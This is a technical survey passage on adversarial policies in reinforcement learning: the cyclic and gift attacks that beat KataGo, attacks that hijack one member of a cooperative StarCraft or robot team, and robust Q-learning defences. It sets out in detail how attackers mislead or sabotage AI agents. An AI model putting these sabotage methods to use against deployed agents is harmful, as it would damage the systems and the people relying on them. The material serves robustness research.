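The simulated robots were not expert players, so their failures might have come from a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make the program stronger.

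The adversary also uses a network and a search. It trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. This requires grey-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Training starts against early, weaker versions of KataGo because an untrained adversary that lost every game to the final version would learn slowly.

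The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

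A second attack, on the patched program, produced a different strategy. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

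Amateurs beat both adversaries. The cyclic adversary plays Go poorly but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so its success depends on a specific weakness in KataGo. Other programs share some of that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

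### Defended Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as they had originally, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

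Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The table gives the results of new attacks on each defended program.

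| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions in training, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
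| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Its training data had prepared it only for attacks that use rings of stones.

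None of the defences stopped new attacks, but they made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the victim's training compute and won easily at 512 visits, but almost never at 4,096. Blocking a known attack took little compute. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

The victim's failure to generalise is the more surprising result. After nine rounds of cyclic attacks, it beat all eight earlier adversaries but still lost to new cyclic attacks that differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle. The transformer also lost, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots.

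### Weak everywhere or weak in rare states

An adversary can win often because the victim plays badly in general, or because the victim plays well except in situations it has rarely met. In the experiments above, the Kick and Defend victims often lost even to limp or random opponents, which is a sign of general weakness. KataGo is the clearest example of the second explanation, because it beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

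A rare failure barely changes an agent's average results. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 90% of ordinary shots but only 10% of feints. If one kick in 1,000 is a feint, the goalkeeper still saves 89.92% of shots overall, and only that one kick gives it practice against feints. An attacker that feints on every kick reduces the save rate to 10%.

More of the usual training may help a victim that is weak overall, but a strong victim needs practice in the states where it fails, and those states must first be found. Training an adversary is one way to find them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another, MADRID, which searches for game settings in which a strong policy fails. Because it searches directly instead of training an adversary, MADRID is fast and does not depend on the victim's design. However, a failure in one of these settings is dangerous only if an opponent could bring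 that setting about in play.

### Attacks with less access or less control

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack on a fixed victim in which the attacker has no access to the victim's internals but sees everything the victim observes. A language model helps redesign the adversary's reward during training, and the attack concentrates on critical states, where a bad action by the victim does the most damage. Two other 2025 studies examine how little information an attacker needs against cooperative teams. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* trains imitations of the victims from their observations and actions, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers attackers with too little data to train such imitations.

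An attacker might not control the opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack carried out through a third agent that is neither the victim's opponent nor its teammate, such as a bystander on a road.

Control can also be partial. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this by applying the PR-MDP mixture to the victim's opponent, with ε as the deviation probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return changes by at most

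2ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can lower the victim's return by at most 2. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 10, so it no longer guarantees the victim any return. Limited control can still be useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection. In a simulated sumo game, an attack with ε = 0.2 won as often as a full takeover but changed the states the victim encountered much less.

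Some researchers instead require the adversary to act rationally. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the adversary minimises the victim's return but must play a best response to some possible partner. In the crate game, robot B could still sort while A lifts, because sorting is B's best response to an A that sorts. If B could also smash the crate, with a penalty of 100 whatever A did, the restriction would rule out smashing. Researchers can use such an adversary to test how a victim copes with sensible but incompatible partners, but they learn little about how it copes with sabotage.

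### Defences with a proof

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* points out that nearly all proposed defences target a specific, known attack, which leaves the attacker free to design another. Retraining against each new attack may not solve the problem. If a goalkeeper retrains against feints, it learns to dive away from the lean. The next adversary then shoots the way it leans, and the goalkeeper goes back to its first policy. Guo and colleagues (2023) show that such alternating training may never converge, even in simple zero-sum games.

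Their own defence, PATROL, looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing its policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, let V(π, σ) be the victim's expected return when it plays π and its opponent plays σ. If (π*, σ*) is an equilibrium, then

V(π*, σ) ≥ V(π*, σ*) for every opponent policy σ.

An adversary can therefore do no more damage than the equilibrium opponent already does. The goalkeeper's equilibrium policy is to dive at random, which protects it against feints but raises the share of honest kickers' shots it concedes from 10% to 50%. Guo and colleagues report that PATROL's policies nevertheless did better than those from earlier training methods, even without an attack. They prove that training approaches an equilibrium in the limit, which is weaker than a guarantee after a given amount of training. The proof covers only two players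 with opposed interests, so it doesn't apply to an attack through a neutral third agent.

Liu and colleagues bound the training time. In each round of one version of their method, the attacker finds its best response to the current victim, then the victim takes one small step to improve against it. The victim's average worst-case return comes within δ of the best possible after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Since finding a full best response takes a lot of computation, a second version lets both sides learn together but makes the victim learn far more slowly, which keeps the attacker close to its best response. In the theorem, the victim's learning rate scales as δ⁸ and the attacker's as δ⁴, so at δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the victim learns 10,000 times more slowly.

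The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and that no important state is too hard to reach from the starting states. The first condition is realistic for Kuhn Poker, a tiny card game, but not for simulated robots. In Kuhn Poker, the version with full best responses converged fastest and produced the least exploitable victims. Liu and colleagues tested the second version on robot sumo with neural networks, and newly trained attackers won less often against its victims than against those from self-play and other baselines. They trained the attackers with PPO, so the comparison covers only the weaknesses that PPO could find.

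## Attacks through a compromised teammate

Agents in a cooperative team learn to rely on one another, so an attacker who takes over one of them harms the team even with a simple attack. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) contrasts a compromised teammate with one that stops working. The compromised teammate keeps acting and appears functional, so it can mislead the others.

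### Direct damage and damage through influence

Suppose five warehouse robots each deliver 10 parcels an hour, for a total of 50. If one robot switches off, the team delivers 40. If an attacker instead drives that robot to the wrong loading bay and a second robot follows it, the team delivers 30. The attack costs 20 parcels, but half of that loss would have followed from any breakdown. In general,

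total damage = (clean return − return with an idle teammate) + (return with an idle teammate − return under attack).

The first bracket is direct damage, which comes from losing one contributor. The second is the additional damage from the attacker's choice of actions. Some of this may come from influence, where the compromised agent changes what its teammates do, and some from sabotage, such as ramming a shelf. If a study reports only the total, the loss of a contributor can look like a clever attack.

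An absent teammate is another useful comparison, and it can give a different result from an idle one. An idle robot may block an aisle, and the others may wait for it, so it can hurt the team's performance more than a missing robot would.

### Misleading one agent through its observations

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a StarCraft team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, which fought an enemy team with the same units. The team had trained with QMIX, in which each agent has its own Q-function and a mixing network combines the agents' Q-values into an estimate for the whole team. The attacker could alter only what one Stalker observed.

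The attacker first uses Q-learning to learn which actions by the Stalker would lower the team's reward most, while the other four agents keep their policies fixed. Then, at each step of a battle, the attacker makes small changes to the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network picks the harmful action. Because the attacker alters the Stalker's actions only through its observations, this is strictly a case of observation uncertainty.

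The attacker needs the first stage because the team's own value estimates are unreliable for planning sabotage. QMIX learns the value of joint actions by assuming that every agent picks its best action, so its estimates are inaccurate when an agent misbehaves.

To test the first stage alone, Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker's actions directly and ran 500 games with each way of choosing them.

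| How the Stalker acts | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Action with its lowest Q-value | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned adversary | 9.39 | 0% |

The complete attack, which worked through observations, did almost exactly as much damage as direct control, cutting the reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate to zero. The reward stayed well above zero because the game also rewards damage to enemy units, which a losing team can still inflict.

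However, a Stalker that acts at random already causes 8.90 of the 10.61 points of damage in the table, or 84%, and the learned adversary adds only the other 1.71. The study has no run with an idle or absent Stalker. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later disabled one randomly chosen unit on the same map, where five units fight five, and the win rate of a QMIX team fell from 97.6% to 0%.

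The replays are consistent with this. Under the learned adversary, the Stalker left its team at once, hid until the others were nearly dead, then walked towards the enemy and usually died too. It only sometimes lured teammates along with it.

The second stage can fail because some harmful actions have Q-values so far below that of the Stalker's preferred action that no small change in the input will produce them. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the first stage, which grows with this gap. With the penalty, the input changes added up to 8.3 on average across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1, or about 0.09 per feature. Because many mistakes are harmless, a cruder attack that only pushed the Stalker away from its preferred action left the team with a win rate of 28.7%, far higher than with a Stalker acting at random.

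*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets one Stalker in this setting and reports that its attack lowers reward more than an earlier method built for cooperative teams.

### Luring teammates with ordinary actions

Adversarial minority influence targets the compromised agent's teammates. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) takes the name from social psychology, where a minority can sway a majority. The adversary controls every action of one agent but cannot directly alter anyone's observations. Because the teammates can see what that agent does, the adversary learns to choose actions that mislead them.

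This requires a measure of influence. A common choice is mutual information, which states how much knowing one agent's action a reduces the uncertainty about another agent's next action b:

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and both terms are conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. But mutual information is high whenever two agents' actions are closely correlated, regardless of which agent influences the other. Because the teammates' policies are fixed and the adversary's is not, the adversary could most easily raise the measure by learning to conform to what its teammates would do anyway.

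Li and colleagues therefore drop the term H(b | a), which rewards conformity. The remainder depends on the teammate's average response to the adversary's policy, which they predict with a network trained on past play. They compare this response with a target action. In games with discrete actions, the influence score is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target.

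Suppose the target is for a teammate to retreat. The teammate retreats with probability 0.8 if the adversary steps back and 0.2 if it steps forward. If the adversary does each half the time, the average retreat probability is 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1. If it steps back 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.74 and the score to −0.52. The adversary's reward at each step is its ordinary reward for harming the team plus a weight λ times the sum of these scores over all teammates.

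A second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, picks the targets. It sees the whole state, is used only during training, and earns the same reward as the adversary for harming the team. It learns by trial and error to pick targets that hurt the team over a whole episode and that the adversary has some chance of bringing about. The oracle settles on specific targets for teammates that respond strongly to the adversary, but its targets stay varied for a teammate that hardly responds, which amounts to keeping that teammate from its best action.

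The target actions can harm the team even when each looks harmless on its own. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the oracle encouraged some marines to go north while others went east, so the team met the enemy in two groups. Later it encouraged them to shoot at different enemies, so they killed none quickly. An attack that sought each marine's worst individual action might have missed both choices.

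Li and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with MAPPO, in six StarCraft tasks and six tasks in which several agents move the joints of a simulated robot. It did more harm than four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. One competitor, the attack of Gleave and colleagues, is the same method with λ = 0. On the two tasks where Li and colleagues varied λ, a positive value did better than zero. Because the adversary has the same body and powers in both cases, this is fair evidence that rewarding influence helps. On one robot task, however, the version that kept the conformity term, and so measured influence badly, did worse than the attack with no influence reward.

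Adversarial minority influence was also tested on ten e-puck2s, small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between all the robots, including itself. Each attack had ten trials. Under the competing attacks, the adversary drove off and the other nine gathered as usual, so almost all the damage came directly from the adversary's own movement. Under adversarial minority influence, one of the nine left the group and joined the adversary. The difference in reward between this attack and the best competitor was statistically significant.

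That robot's defection is the clearest sign of influence in these experiments, but it involves only one victim in nine. Li and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks, not with an idle agent, so the share of the damage that comes from influence is unknown. That share may be small on the simulated robots, because an agent that controls one joint can disrupt the whole body by moving that joint badly.

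### Choosing which agents to attack, and when

When one agent is attacked, the others may be able to offset the harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calls this cooperative resistance. It also notes that the harm from several compromised agents need not equal the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose three robots carry a crate that needs only two. If any one lets go, the other two hold on and nothing is lost. If two let go together, the crate falls and the team loses 10, even though the separate harms add up to 0.

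*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack around this gap. The attacker picks one agent at random and, for one step, replaces its action with the one that has the lowest value according to the team's joint Q-function. For the next few steps, usually three, the attacker does the same to a group of agents most likely to help the first target.

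To find the helpers, the attacker calculates how a single learning update in response to the first strike would change each teammate's Q-values. The team's policies stay fixed during a test, so the attacker never applies this update and uses it only to estimate who would react. The attacker then uses the softmax function to convert the old and new Q-values into action probabilities, and selects the teammates whose probabilities change most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

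For example, teammates C and D might each assign a value of 2 to both healing and shooting, which gives each action a probability of 0.5. The update raises the value of healing to 3 for C and 2.2 for D. C's probability of healing rises to 0.73, a divergence of 0.12, and D's rises to 0.55, a divergence of 0.005. The attacker targets C because its divergence is larger.

Timing matters as well, since an order to retreat does little harm before the enemy is in range. The attacker uses a network trained on past battles to predict the coming states, then estimates how much an attack starting at each of the next 20 steps would reduce the joint value. The larger the loss from attacking now compared with later, the more likely the attacker is to attack now, and a lower temperature setting strengthens this preference. For example, if there were only three steps with predicted losses of 3, 1 and 1,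 the chance of attacking immediately would be 96% at a temperature of 0.5, the setting the researchers chose, and 38% at a temperature of 10.

On average across six StarCraft maps, QMIX teams won 98.7% of battles without an attack and 78.6% when the attacker picked agents, moments and actions at random. They won 69.6% against EGA, an earlier attack that combines several adversaries but strikes one agent at a time, and 39.4% against the Wolfpack attack. The win rate under Wolfpack varied widely by map. It was 11.4% with eight marines but 84.4% with three Stalkers, where EGA did more damage.

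Some of Wolfpack's advantage over EGA may come from replacing more actions. The attack budget counts the steps in which any action changes, so replacing three agents' actions at once uses no more of the budget than replacing one. With three helpers and three follow-up steps, a Wolfpack attack replaces up to ten actions in four steps, while a single-agent attack replaces four.

Lee and colleagues (2025) found better evidence that the choices matter by changing one part of the attack at a time, on the two maps where methods differed most. Attacking the agents nearest to the first target did less damage than attacking the predicted helpers. Making the same number of attacks at random moments also did less damage.

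In large teams, finding the most vulnerable agents is itself a problem. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a method for selecting them. In three environments, compromising the agents it selected did more harm than compromising agents chosen at random or those with the most connections.

### Breaking the link between two groups

The 2026 attack by Lee and colleagues, from the same research group, splits the team into two groups and tries to make each irrelevant to the other. It drops value minimisation because QMIX's estimates are unreliable for actions that a well-trained team would not take, and attacks that rely on them often make units shuffle back and forth. The new attack blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. It also replaces some of the smaller group's actions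 with those that have the least mutual information with the other group's actions. In practice, marines retreat from the fight and a medical unit moves away from the soldiers it should heal.

The same study measured win rates with units disabled, which makes a fairer test possible. The table gives the results for ordinary QMIX teams.

| Team | No attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled | Two units disabled |
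|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 96.0% | 38.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 3 Stalkers | 99.2% | 66.7% | 6.2% | 5.2% | – |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97.6% | 39.2% | 3.1% | 0% | – |
| 8 Marines | 92.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% | – |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 98.8% | 52.7% | 18.8% | 80.8% | 35.4% |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 98.6% | 29.5% | 0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |

In the three smallest teams, the Wolfpack attack does much less harm than a missing unit, because the attack lasts only a few steps and the unit is gone for the whole battle. The interaction-breaking attack replaces one agent's actions at every step on these maps, but does no more harm than removing that agent would. A test on such small teams can hardly reveal influence, since direct damage alone brings the win rate close to zero.

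The two largest teams can absorb the loss of a unit. Wolfpack attacks lower their win rates more than removing one unit does, but less than removing two. In the 2025 tests on these maps, the attacker struck at most twice per battle, for four steps each time, so brief, well-chosen attacks did more harm than permanently losing a unit. The size of the effect is uncertain. Results varied widely between training runs in both studies, and on the map with the Medivac, the 2025 study measured a win rate of 10.4% under the same attack, compared with 29.5% in the table.

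The interaction-breaking attack does more harm than the loss of two units, but it can replace the actions of up to four agents on these maps, and it also hides part of what both groups see. Its results therefore combine action uncertainty with observation uncertainty and are not fairly comparable to the loss of one or two units.

### What each attacker must know and control

| Attack | Knowledge | Control during use |
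|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A simulator with the team in it; the victim's network and observations | One agent's observations |
| Adversarial minority influence | The full state and a reward during training; afterwards only its own observations | All actions of one agent |
| Wolfpack | The full state and the team's Q-functions | Actions of several agents, for a few steps |
| Interaction-breaking | Records of the whole team's play; the full state and all chosen actions during use | Observations in both groups and actions in the smaller one |

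Adversarial minority influence requires the least knowledge from the attacker, who doesn't need the teammates' network weights or rewards and doesn't choose which agent to control. This fits someone who hijacks one robot or joins a shared system as an ordinary participant, provided they can practise in a good simulator against copies of the team.

Zhu and colleagues argue that bounded changes to observations are a weaker intervention than taking over an agent, and closer to interference with sensors. But an attacker who changes observations usually has to know more. Zhu and colleagues' attacker sees the whole state and knows which algorithms the team uses, and Lin and colleagues' attacker has the victim's network. The black-box attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* avoids this by using imitations of the victims. It also selects the most important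 agent and the action to induce.

The Wolfpack attacker needs the most access to actions. Its first target is random and the helpers it attacks next depend on the situation, so it must be able to reach almost any agent at short notice. An intruder with that much access could instead permanently disable several robots. Lee and colleagues designed both of their attacks mainly as training opponents, and an unrealistically well-informed attacker may be an advantage for that purpose.

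## Q-learning that plans for replaced actions

A learner with a Q-function already has an estimate of which actions would do the most harm. It can use that estimate in training to plan for an attacker it has never met. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimates towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state. Robust versions of Q-learning replace the maximum with a more pessimistic value and leave the rest of the update alone. They differ mainly in how often they assume an attack and in which agents they assume the attacker controls.

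### Planning for a constant opponent

Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q in 1994 for zero-sum games between two players. Its Q-function scores pairs of actions, a for the defender and b for the opponent. As Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021) describe it in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over π, min over b, of Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a, b), summed over a.

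The defender chooses probabilities π for its own actions. The opponent knows these probabilities but does not see which action the defender draws, and it replies with the action that is worst for the defender on average.

A linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, finds π. In the crate game, let p be the probability that robot A lifts and v the reward it can guarantee. The program maximises v subject to

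v ≤ 4 + 6p (if B lifts) and v ≤ 6 − 6p (if B sorts), with p between 0 and 1.

The solution is p = 1/6 and v = 5, the same random policy as before. If a step with no reward leads to the crate game and γ is 0.9, the target for that step is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Ordinary Q-learning over joint actions would set the target to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

According to Nisioti and colleagues, minimax-Q provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. However, it requires the opponent to be hostile at every step, and the designer must specify in advance which player is the opponent. Neither requirement suits a team in which members nearly always cooperate and any member might fail.

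### Mixing the best and worst next actions

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, drop the assumption of constant hostility. If an attacker takes control in the next state with probability α, their target for a single agent is

r + γ [(1 − α) max Q(s′, a′) + α min Q(s′, a′)].

They write the probability as κ and call the change to the target the κ operator. The bracket has the same form as the value of a state in the PR-MDP. Computing it doesn't require a second learner to play the attacker, because the minimum is over the agent's own actions and uses its own Q-function.

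In the earlier example of the robot on a ledge, with α = 0.02 and no discounting, the value of the critical point is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Ordinary updates then carry this value back to the place where the robot chooses its route, and the robot takes the detour because it is worth more, at 8.

The robot can learn this without suffering an attack, but its value estimates have to reflect the danger of the ledge. If exploration never takes it over the edge, and the estimate for that action stays at its starting value of 0, the estimated value of the critical point is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, and the robot takes the ledge. The method therefore works best in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

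The operator also covers other kinds of deviation. The designer can list several policies that might take control, such as a uniformly random one for a faulty motor, and give each a probability that may depend on the state. The value of the next state is then the average over these policies, weighted by their probabilities.

Klima and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this target converges for any fixed α. Suppose no estimate in the table is wrong by more than 10. Then the largest and smallest estimates in a state, and any weighted average of the two, are also wrong by at most 10. Discounting with γ = 0.9 reduces the largest possible error in the expected target to 9, then to 8.1 on the next round, and so on towards zero. An update that shrinks errors this way is called a contraction. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and learning rates that fall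 at a suitable pace. If α shrinks to zero during training, the estimates converge to those of ordinary Q-learning.

They apply the same change to Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the agent currently takes, including exploratory ones. Ordinary Expected SARSA therefore already allows for some missteps, which matters when interpreting their results. For example, if an agent explores on 10% of steps, its estimates for a path beside a cliff include the chance of randomly stepping off.

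The experiments used two small grid worlds. In cliff walking, each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. In the puddle world, two agents steer one robot. One agent can stay, move up or move down, and the other can stay, move left, move right or move two squares right. The penalty is 1 for each move and 100 for each puddle.

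When attacks occurred on 10% of steps during training, the robust methods earned more than the ordinary ones over the first 100 episodes. After 100,000 episodes, they still did better than Q-learning and SARSA, but their advantage over Expected SARSA was less consistent. Klima and colleagues also trained every method without attacks, then attacked the finished policies on 0.1% to 20% of steps, with α set to the true rate. In the puddle world, robust Q-learning did best over the whole range. In cliff walking, the robust methods were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, which the researchers attribute to the small number of safe, low-penalty paths in that grid.

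When several routes are equally short, an agent can protect itself without taking a longer path. In the puddle world, at an attack probability of 0.1%, robust Q-learning chose a path as short as ordinary Q-learning's but further from the puddles. At higher probabilities it took longer paths. In a final test, α stayed at 0.1 in training while the true rate varied, and the robust methods still beat the ordinary ones in most cases. This suggests that a rough estimate of α can be good enough, at least in grids this small. All the experiments used γ = 1, though, so the contraction argument doesn't cover them.

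### How much experience the robust target needs

A proof of convergence doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) answer this question for a single agent in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, using an algorithm called Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC). It applies to episodes of H steps with S states, A actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The best robust value of a state has the same form as in the κ operator, but also depends on how many steps remain in the episode. They write α as ρ.

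ARRLC keeps two estimates of each Q-value, an optimistic one that is very likely too high and a pessimistic one that is very likely too low. The agent intends the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about, and the adversary chooses the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. At each training step, the algorithm executes the intended action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action otherwise. This gives it experience of harmful actions, whereas the κ operator relies on ordinary exploration to encounter them. After each episode, ARRLC recalculates both estimates from the last step back to the first, using the rewards and transitions it has observed.

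The two estimates also provide the certificate in the algorithm's name, which is a bound on how far the current policy is from optimal. If the optimistic value at the start of an episode is 62 and the pessimistic value is 58, then with high probability the current policy earns at least 58 on average against the worst adversary in the model, and no policy could earn more than 62. The current policy is therefore within 4 of the best possible. ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest gap between the two estimates.

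With high probability, the robust value of the returned policy is within ε of the best possible after a number of episodes proportional to

S A H³ / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that ε is small. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many episodes. The regret, which is the sum of the shortfalls over K episodes, grows in proportion to √(S A H³ K). Four times as many episodes therefore double the total shortfall and halve the average.

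An ordinary MDP is the case α = 0, and no algorithm for ordinary MDPs can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Planning for replaced actions therefore does not change how the data requirement grows. Methods that treat the agent and the adversary as players in a general zero-sum game need more data. Liu and colleagues cite one that needs more by a factor of A, the number of actions, and another that needs more by a factor of H².

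The bound is much too large to use for deciding how many episodes to train. For a grid of 48 squares with four actions, 100 steps per episode and ε = 1, the formula gives 192 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues report about five seconds of computing per 100 episodes of cliff walking. At that rate, 192 million episodes would take about 111 days.

ARRLC builds a model of the rewards and transitions, so it is not quite Q-learning. The paper also contains a model-free version that updates the optimistic and pessimistic estimates directly. After the t-th visit to a state and action, it adds a bonus proportional to √(H³/t) to the optimistic target and subtracts the same amount from the pessimistic one. This version stores less than ARRLC but needs more data, with a bound proportional to S A H⁵ / ε².

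Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on cliff walking and on balancing a pendulum on a moving cart. They trained it with α = 0.2 and tested the policies at a range of perturbation rates. ARRLC earned much more reward under perturbation than a similar algorithm that did not plan for it, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. The test perturbations were either random actions or one fixed action, which was a step down in cliff walking and a 0.5 newton push to the left on the cart. These perturbations are weaker than the adversary in the theorem, which may choose a different action in every state.

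### Two agents and one attacker

The bound could apply to a team if one controller chose every agent's action, but A would be the number of joint actions and the adversary would replace every agent's action at once. Klima and colleagues instead assume that the attacker controls at most one of two agents, and controls each equally often. The agents share one Q-function over joint actions during training. A hypothetical state shows how this changes the target.

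| Q-value | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes up** | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 goes down** | 6 | 5 |

If nobody deviates, the agents choose up and left, which is worth 10. If the attacker takes agent 1, the team's value is 6, because agent 2 can go left and the worst the attacker can then do is go down. If the attacker takes agent 2, agent 1 can go down, and the worst reply is right, for a value of 5. With a total attack probability of 0.2, the value is

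0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.1.

In this calculation, the healthy agent adapts to the attack. The version based on Expected SARSA instead averages over the policy the healthy agent follows. If both agents nearly always choose up and left, an attack on agent 1 still leaves 6, but an attack on agent 2 leaves only 2, because agent 1 keeps going up. The value falls to 8.8, which is a better estimate for a team that cannot detect the attack.

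### RoM-Q and the most damaging target

Nisioti and colleagues built RoM-Q (robust multi-agent Q-learning) for an attacker who chooses which agents to control and which actions they take. The designer sets K, the number of agents the attacker can control.

Training resembles ordinary Q-learning over joint actions. With probability 0.1 in their experiments, the team takes a random joint action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value. It observes the reward and the next state, then updates the Q-value towards r + γV(s′). RoM-Q differs in how it calculates V:

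1. It lists every set of K agents that the attacker could control.
2. For each set, it solves a linear program like the one in minimax-Q, with the remaining agents as the defender and the agents in the set as the opponent.
3. It compares the resulting values and takes the lowest as V.
4. It stores the defenders' policy from that worst case.

With K = 1, the example has two possible sets.

| Attacker controls | Defender's choice | Attacker's reply | Value |
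|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary Q-learning) | Up and left | – | 10 |
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 goes left | Down | 6 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 goes down | Right | 5 |

RoM-Q therefore backs up 5, whereas Q-learning would back up 10. If the step leading to this state earned a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, RoM-Q's target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for Q-learning. Minimax-Q would back up 6 or 5, depending on which agent the designer named as the opponent.

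RoM-Q has no α, so its target assumes an attack at every future step. For a team that is seldom attacked, this is the bigger departure from the κ operator. A designer could combine the two ideas by backing up 10(1 − α) + 5α, which is 9 at α = 0.2, close to the 9.1 for an attacker who picks either agent at random. In this example, assuming constant attacks lowers the value far more than assuming the attacker picks the most damaging agent to attack.

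### What the defenders are assumed to know

The paper's equation for the target does not match its pseudocode. In the equation, the attacker acts first and the defenders choose the best response. In the pseudocode, the defenders first commit to probabilities, as in minimax-Q. The order makes no difference in the example above, but it does in the crate game. If B sorts and A can respond, A also sorts and the team earns 6. If A must commit to probabilities first, it can guarantee only 5.

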